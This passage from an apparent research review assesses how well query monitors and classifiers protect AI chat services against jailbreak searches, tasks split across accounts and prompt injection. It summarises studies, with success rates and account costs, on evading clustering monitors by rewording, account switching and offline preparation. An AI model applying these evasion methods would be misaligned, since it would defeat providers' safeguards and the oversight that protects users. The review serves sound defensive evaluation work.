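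Retrying raises an attacker's chance of success and also gives the attacker information. Suppose a task has four pieces and the monitor independently allows each attempt at a piece half the time. With one attempt per piece, the attacker gets all four 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). With five attempts per piece, the repetition formula gives a 97 percent chance of getting each piece and an 88 percent chance of getting all four. An attacker can do better by learning which kinds of request pass. In simulations with one final attempt per piece, an attacker who had learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked earlier requests succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one who never changed approach.

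The service learns much less than the attacker from blocked requests, because it can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or a customer. A monitor can prevent attackers from succeeding through repeated attempts if it always refuses one piece the task requires, regardless of wording or account, but it then refuses that piece to honest users too.

### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on programming tasks run only in a sandbox. Commercial models refused each complete task, and a local model without safeguards couldn't do it alone. But the commercial service answered requests for the separate pieces, and the assembled program passed its tests. The final set had 91 tasks with 365 pieces, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They also used 1.5 million ordinary requests as background traffic.

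The researchers compared ten policies, including one with no defense and one that was given the exact piece each request supplied. A policy counted as usable only if it blocked at most 1 percent of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5 percent of the background. The researchers set thresholds on some families of related tasks and tested on 20 other families, then on 11 from outside the main set. The table shows six of the policies, with one attempt per piece.

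| Policy | Attack success, 20 families | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, 11 outside families | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cluster monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

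No policy both stopped attacks and stayed within the limits. On the outside families, when harmless requests for the same pieces were most common, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two, under every policy that stayed within the limits. When there was only one harmless request for the same pieces per attack request, the sequential monitor held the attack success rate to 40 percent with one attempt, but the rate rose to 84 percent with five.

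The rows for existing monitors are weak evidence about the original designs. The adapted cluster and sequential monitors used a small language model that processed only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched harmless requests opened with more than 400 characters of background text, so the model's input rarely included the question. TwinGate processed less than 5 percent of a typical request. Fixing this helped TwinGate recognize sensitive requests, but it still blocked nothing at any setting within both limits.

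The last row is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how well a monitor identifies the pieces of an attack. With every piece correctly identified and one record for all users, the policy stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests, but every attack succeeded because each of its requests came from a new account.

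Whether blocking a fifth is too much depends on the subject. In one set of traffic, the matched requests made up 0.061 percent of harmless requests, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about 0.016 percent of the total. A company guarding against a few catastrophic tasks might accept that. It would still need a complete list of those tasks and their pieces. The policy had such a list, but a real service would not.

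### How much depends on free accounts and retries

The attacker in this model can open a new account for every request at no cost. Real accounts cost money, but these attacks needed few of them. Without a defense, the average attack on the outside families used 3.45 requests, each from its own account. With five attempts allowed, the sequential monitor raised the average to 5.42. At $20 per account, the attacks would cost about $69 and $108. The same price would be a serious obstacle to an automated jailbreak search that loses thousands of accounts. Larger tasks would need more pieces, but an account fee would have to be very high to deter the small ones.

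The proof that success approaches certainty requires many attempts, but two were often enough in the experiment, so unlimited retries matter less than they seem to. A limit on attempts per account also has no effect on someone who changes accounts for each attempt.

The assumption that accounts leave no common trace may overestimate attackers. When Brown and colleagues tested their cluster monitor, they found that people reused variants of their attacks across accounts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, they argue that changing accounts can itself create unusual patterns, and note that Anthropic identified and banned accounts involved in the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

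It is also unclear how many honest people ask for the same pieces as attackers. Language models wrote the matched requests, and Sun and colleagues had no data on how real users share answers. Their success rates also leave out tasks that decomposition couldn't complete with no defense in place, and it completed 262 of the 491 tasks screened.

### Evidence from outside the log

Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts reliably, making new identities harder to obtain, and controlling how people use the answers. In their model, a monitor that could identify who would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking a harmless request. Payment records, reputation or identity checks could provide some of that information, and privacy-preserving credentials might do so while revealing less about the customer. But several real people, each with a valid identity, can still cooperate.

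Making accounts harder to get works best when getting one takes more than money. An attacker who needs four accounts can easily pay for them, but may struggle to find four verified people or wait months for the accounts to build a reputation. Honest new customers would face the same delay.

A service can control how people use its answers without knowing who they are. It can restrict an agent's tools and permissions, or run its code only in a sandbox. If users have to assemble and run a program in the sandbox, the service can inspect the finished program before releasing it. But once the service has sent the pieces as text, it can't stop someone from combining them elsewhere, so this protection requires that no one, including honest programmers, can freely take code out of the sandbox.

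## What the image and chat cases share and where they differ

Chat monitors and image detectors both assume that someone searching for a way past a safeguard sends related queries. In both fields, monitors worked against attackers who ignored them, and researchers later broke them with attacks designed to defeat them. But some of the conditions that made image detectors workable don't hold for chat.

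| Finding from image classifiers | Does it hold for chat? | Main evidence from chat |
|---|---|---|
| A search leaves a trail of related queries | Yes | Clustering cut one automated search's success from 77% to 0% |
| Comparing the inputs directly reveals the trail | In part | This can link near-copies of a message, but not reworded requests |
| Ordinary users rarely send similar inputs | No | Clustering raised wrongful blocks from 0.35% to 3.5% |
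| The attack must stay close to an original | Only in its aim | Attackers can change the wording completely |
| Each success covers one input | No | A jailbreak developed on one question worked on others |
| Attacks prepared elsewhere escape query monitors | Yes | Prompts found on GPT-4 worked on Gemini 44% of the time |
| Switching accounts defeats a per-account record | Yes, but a single conversation stays visible | A standard monitor reliably caught tasks split within one conversation, but only 20% of those split across accounts |

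### The trail and how to recognize it

Davies and colleagues describe their attack on chat classifiers as decision-based and name the Boundary Attack on images as its closest relative. Both attacks get one bit of information per query. An image attacker also knows how far the current picture is from the original, and so can easily tell whether a step made progress. A chat attacker has no such measure, and Davies and colleagues write that most of their attack's effort goes into estimating whether a change helped. This may partly explain why the attack needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier, while the best label-only image attacks need a few hundred.

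A strong classifier and a monitor support each other because the classifier lengthens the attacker's search, which gives the monitor more evidence it can use to detect the attack. With a weak classifier, an attacker may succeed before the monitor has many queries to compare. A decomposition attack may not produce this kind of evidence.

Related queries are harder to recognize in text than in images. Blacklight compares images by counting the hash values they share, but a chat monitor has to judge whether two differently worded messages mean the same thing. It uses an embedding model for this, which can make mistakes. Some image detectors also use learned measures of similarity, with mixed results. AdvQDet recognized altered copies that older detectors missed, but it also confused different traffic signs.

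Harmless images can also be similar to one another. Blacklight wrongly flagged well under 1 percent of unrelated photographs but 25 percent of consecutive film frames. Traffic on most chat services is more like the film frames, with many similar harmless queries, so a chat monitor must also judge whether a group of similar queries is harmful. This extra step, which image detectors did not include, gives attackers another component to fool.

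### Rewording and reuse

An image attacker has to end with an image close to the original, although DazzlePatch showed that the queries along the way can look quite different. A chat attacker can use any wording at any stage, but the aim is always to get an answer to the forbidden request. A monitor that groups messages by meaning can use this unchanging aim, unless the attacker splits the task into parts that are each innocent on their own.

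In their November 2026 test of clustering monitors, Sabolić and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the query contained the harmful request word for word, and their version of PAIR could not rephrase it. Real attackers can reword their requests, so the monitor's good results against standard attacks may overstate how well it would group those requests.

A successful jailbreak is also worth more than a successful adversarial image. Davies and colleagues developed theirs on a single question, then tried it on biology questions it had never met. They graded the replies on technical detail, leaving out empty ones. The average score rose from 0 to 25.5 percent on Anthropic's system and from 0 to 75.6 percent on OpenAI's. With further prompting, the score on Anthropic's system reached 68 percent. (The automated search defeated only the classifiers. To get past the chat models' own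 refusals, the researchers used a jailbreak that people had found.)

When an attack can be reused, it matters more that a monitor stops the attacker before the search ends. Suppose someone wants to alter 1,000 pictures at 200 queries each. A detector that stops the attacker halfway through the 200,000 queries still prevents 500 successes. A universal jailbreak that takes 660,000 queries to find averages 660 queries per request if the attacker uses it 1,000 times, and 6.6 if the attacker uses it 100,000 times. Stopping the search halfway prevents all of those uses, but stopping the attacker just after the search ends may prevent none, since the attacker can carry the jailbreak to a new account.

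The defender also benefits from reuse. Each time someone reuses a jailbreak, the company has another chance to notice it, and one fix can then block all further uses, whereas blocking one adversarial image does not stop the next. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each kind of jailbreak to retrain a classifier against that kind.

### What no query monitor receives

Feng and colleagues excluded transfer attacks from their study of image detectors because these attacks, which an attacker prepares on another model, require a separate defense. The same division makes sense for chat. A monitor can make it harder to develop a jailbreak on the service itself, but the classifier has to withstand jailbreaks developed elsewhere.

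A multi-turn attack is easier to observe because the whole attempt is in one conversation, which has no close equivalent for image classifiers. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught all 29 sessions in which red-teamers split a task within a single conversation. Longer conversations made detection easier only up to roughly 8,000 tokens.

A monitor that checks each conversation separately cannot detect a search spread over many of them. To detect one, a chat service, like an image service, must keep either a record for each account or a single record for all users, and each option has the same drawbacks in both settings.

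### Did the defenses give themselves away?

One explanation for the failures is that attackers learn from a monitor's decisions how to avoid it. The clearest evidence comes from the OARS attack on Blacklight, where the NES attack failed completely until it used the rejections to adjust how much its queries differed from one another.

Other image detectors failed without this kind of leak. The ordinary Square Attack beat GWAD without learning anything from GWAD's decisions. AdvQDet returned stored answers instead of rejections, which defeated OARS but not DazzlePatch. The per-account detector revealed when it had closed an account, but an attacker who changed accounts every 50 queries didn't need that information.

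The chat monitors also failed for a different reason. Sabolić and colleagues worked out offline how to evade them, using their own stand-ins for the monitors' parts. They tried a few candidates on the real monitor at the end of one search, but otherwise didn't use its decisions to design the evasion. They tested three kinds of attack, one for each condition that a clustering monitor has to meet.

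| What went wrong for the monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| It failed to group the attack's queries | 97% success with BPJ, 100% with PAIR |
| It grouped them but judged the group harmless | 100% success with both |
| It blocked groups that included ordinary users' queries | Wrongful blocks rose by 5.2 percentage points |

The 97 percent result assumed that the attacker had the same embedding model as the defender and knew the similarity threshold. When the attacker used three other embedding models as stand-ins, the success rate was still 89 to 91 percent. The attacker also didn't need to know how many queries triggered a review. The true number was five, but in a test on 13 behaviors, attacks that assumed anything from 2 to 20 worked almost every time.

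The difference may lie in what each defense kept secret. Blacklight's random salts prevented attackers from calculating which pictures would collide, so they had to learn from rejections. A chat monitor that uses a general embedding model has no equivalent secret, because other models group text similarly. Sabolić and colleagues also tried clustering queries by the internal values of a safety model. The attack still often succeeded, but the safety model was public, so the test doesn't show whether a private one would help.

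Blocks did help BPJ and PAIR find wording that passed the query classifier, because both attacks needed to know whether each query got through. A service can't easily hide this, since users can see whether they received an answer. CoopGuard's decoys are meant to make it less clear, but they could mislead honest users.

OARS worked because the defenses leaked their decisions, and such leaks keep any iterative search going. But the leaks were not why the chat monitors failed to recognize the search. Hiding the decisions would have slowed the attackers without fixing how the monitors grouped queries.

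### What a stricter threshold costs

Another explanation is that making a monitor stricter drives away customers before it stops attackers. When Feng and colleagues broadened Blacklight's definition of a match, wrongful rejections more than quadrupled to 0.9 percent, but the adaptive attacks still usually succeeded because they spaced their queries farther apart.

The chat monitor started from a worse position, blocking 3.5 percent of harmless queries before any attack. An attacker can also raise that rate deliberately. In the test that raised it by 5.2 percentage points, the attacker sent only 250 queries, or 0.1 percent of the traffic, so each one led to about 50 wrongful blocks on average. A company might then have to loosen the monitor or turn it off, which would help the attacker as much as evading it.

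But the trade-off depends on the monitor, and a better design can improve it. Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor caught more attacks than a standard monitor at the same false positive rate. Anthropic's exchange classifier reduced both refusals and the number of serious flaws found. Sabolić and colleagues gave their query classifier better instructions, which let it stop a well-tuned version of PAIR without causing extra false positives. But the instructions did little against the attack designed to avoid grouping, which still succeeded 87 percent of the time.

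No redesign of this kind can tell apart identical requests sent by unfamiliar accounts. For jailbreak searches, the conflict with ordinary users is therefore an engineering problem, but for split tasks it may be unavoidable unless the service has evidence from outside the log.

### Who played the attacker

Several of the monitors that looked strong were tested by their designers against attackers who adapted. Chen, Carlini and Wagner invented query blinding to attack their own detector, and Blacklight's designers gave an attacker nearly all of its settings. Brown and colleagues gave six red-teamers full access for two months. When the red-teamers tried to deceive the reviewing model itself, the monitor caught 82 percent of 644 sessions. Some other defenses were tested only against attackers who didn't adapt. CoopGuard's main test, for example, used messages written in advance.

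These were serious efforts, but each team chose the adaptive attacks used to test its own defense. Query blinding disguised pictures at random, so its failure was weak evidence that a tuned disguise would also fail. Brown and colleagues' red-teamers were trying to complete hacking exercises, not to run the long jailbreak searches that Sabolić and colleagues later adapted. A better explanation is that the early attackers adapted too little, or toward a different goal.

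Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence for this in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses for language models, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page hijacks an agent that reads it. The defenses relied on added instructions, extra training, separate filters, or hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

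For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work from four general approaches: gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search guided by a language model, and a contest for human attackers. The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority.

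The table shows some of their prompt injection results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text that came with the benchmark, and the search could use up to 800 queries per task. The median includes only successful searches.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Success, fixed attack | Success, automated search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
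| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, yet the search usually succeeded against both. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. GPT-5 Mini's results show even more clearly how little a fixed attack can reveal about a model's weaknesses. With no added defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded 75 percent of the time.

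People did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them. This comparison favors the people, since many of them worked on each task and the search had a single run. But the best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 percent, still more than the search. A defense tested only against automated attacks may therefore still be easy for a skilled person to break.

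None of the 12 defenses keeps a record of earlier queries, so the study provides no direct evidence about stateful monitors. The search also received information that a commercial service need not provide, including the filters' confidence scores. Most important, Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defense worked, not how hard it was to break. That standard is sensible for a filter meant to recognize attacks, but a monitor is partly meant to increase the resources an attack requires, and such a test can't measure that benefit.

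### What the tests of monitors left out

A company that uses a monitor can also ban accounts, check identities, delay its response and repair the classifier. The tests that broke the monitors mostly left these measures out. Davies and colleagues used accounts exempt from bans, Sabolić and colleagues gave the defender no account data, and Sun and colleagues gave attackers free accounts in their model of split tasks. The UK AISI researchers note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, not a team that spent months developing an attack.

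Feng and colleagues counted the accounts they needed to attack the per-account image detector. Their attacks took 2 to 21 accounts, which would cost $20 to $210 at $10 each. That is enough to discourage casual attackers, but not someone with a valuable target.

Bans might not do much better against the adapted chat attacks. In the test on 13 behaviors, the attack designed to avoid grouping took a median of about 1,100 to 1,900 queries, depending on the attacker's settings. If the service flagged half of them and closed each account after ten flags, the attacker would lose 55 to 95 accounts, or $1,100 to $1,900 at $20 each. Under the same rules, someone attacking Anthropic's classifier would lose 33,000 accounts, or $660,000. Most of the difference comes from the length of the search, so bans protect a strong classifier much better than a weak one.

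Repairing the classifier is likewise more useful against longer searches. At one query a second, 1,900 queries take about half an hour, while 660,000 take more than a week. Weekly repairs could interrupt the longer search if it ran on a single account, but would be unlikely to interrupt the shorter one.

Delaying action, for example by closing an account only after a random number of further queries, would interfere most with attackers who learn from each decision. It would do less to hinder attackers who prepared the evasion offline, although it would make their final trials on the real monitor harder to interpret. In a chat service, delay also creates a risk that was absent in the image tests, because the model may give harmful help while the company waits.

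Identity checks could matter more than any of these, because they limit how many accounts one person can get, however much that person is willing to pay. None of the tests measured how many verified accounts an attacker could get, or how many honest users would give up or fail the check.

The companies' defenses may therefore be considerably stronger than the tests of isolated monitors suggest, though nobody has published evidence of how much stronger. The measures missing from those tests, such as bans, also need a low rate of mistakes, so a company couldn't simply add bans to the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues tested.

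### What a fair test would include

A fair test would treat the monitor as one part of a service and give both the attacker and the defender the options they have in practice.

1. Attackers who know how the defense works and have time to adapt. Some should be people competing for prizes, and some should run automated searches. None should belong to the team that built the defense.
2. Permission to prepare offline, with a separate count of attacks that arrive finished, since no query monitor could have stopped their development.
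3. Attack queries and harmless traffic in the same run. Sabolić and colleagues measured attack success without any harmless traffic and measured false positives separately. Combining them would show whether a monitor can do both jobs at one setting.
4. Harmless users who resemble attackers, such as chemists, security researchers and people who write violent fiction. The results should give the number of people wrongly blocked or banned as well as the number of queries.
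5. Realistic accounts, with a price, a waiting period or an identity check, and a fixed rule for closing them. The attacker should have to pay for replacements.
6. A defender who can respond during the test by delaying bans, investigating accounts and repairing the classifier, followed by another round against the repaired system.
7. The same attackers and budgets with and without the defense. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3 percent of submissions against one model succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 percent with it. The filter probably didn't make the model weaker. Such a rate also depends on who took part and how they spent their attempts.
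8. Human checks of whether an attack obtained real help, and trials of each successful jailbreak on new requests. Automated graders are not enough, because attack programs can learn to raise a score without achieving the goal.
9. Results at several budgets, giving the queries, flags, accounts, money and working time behind each success rate, and how much harmful help the attacker received before the service reacted.

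Such a test would be expensive, and a company would have to keep some details of its monitoring private. The company could still let outside testers attack a copy of the whole service under its normal account rules and publish the totals. UK AISI has already tested deployed classifiers with the companies' cooperation, so the main change would be to leave the bans on and count the accounts.
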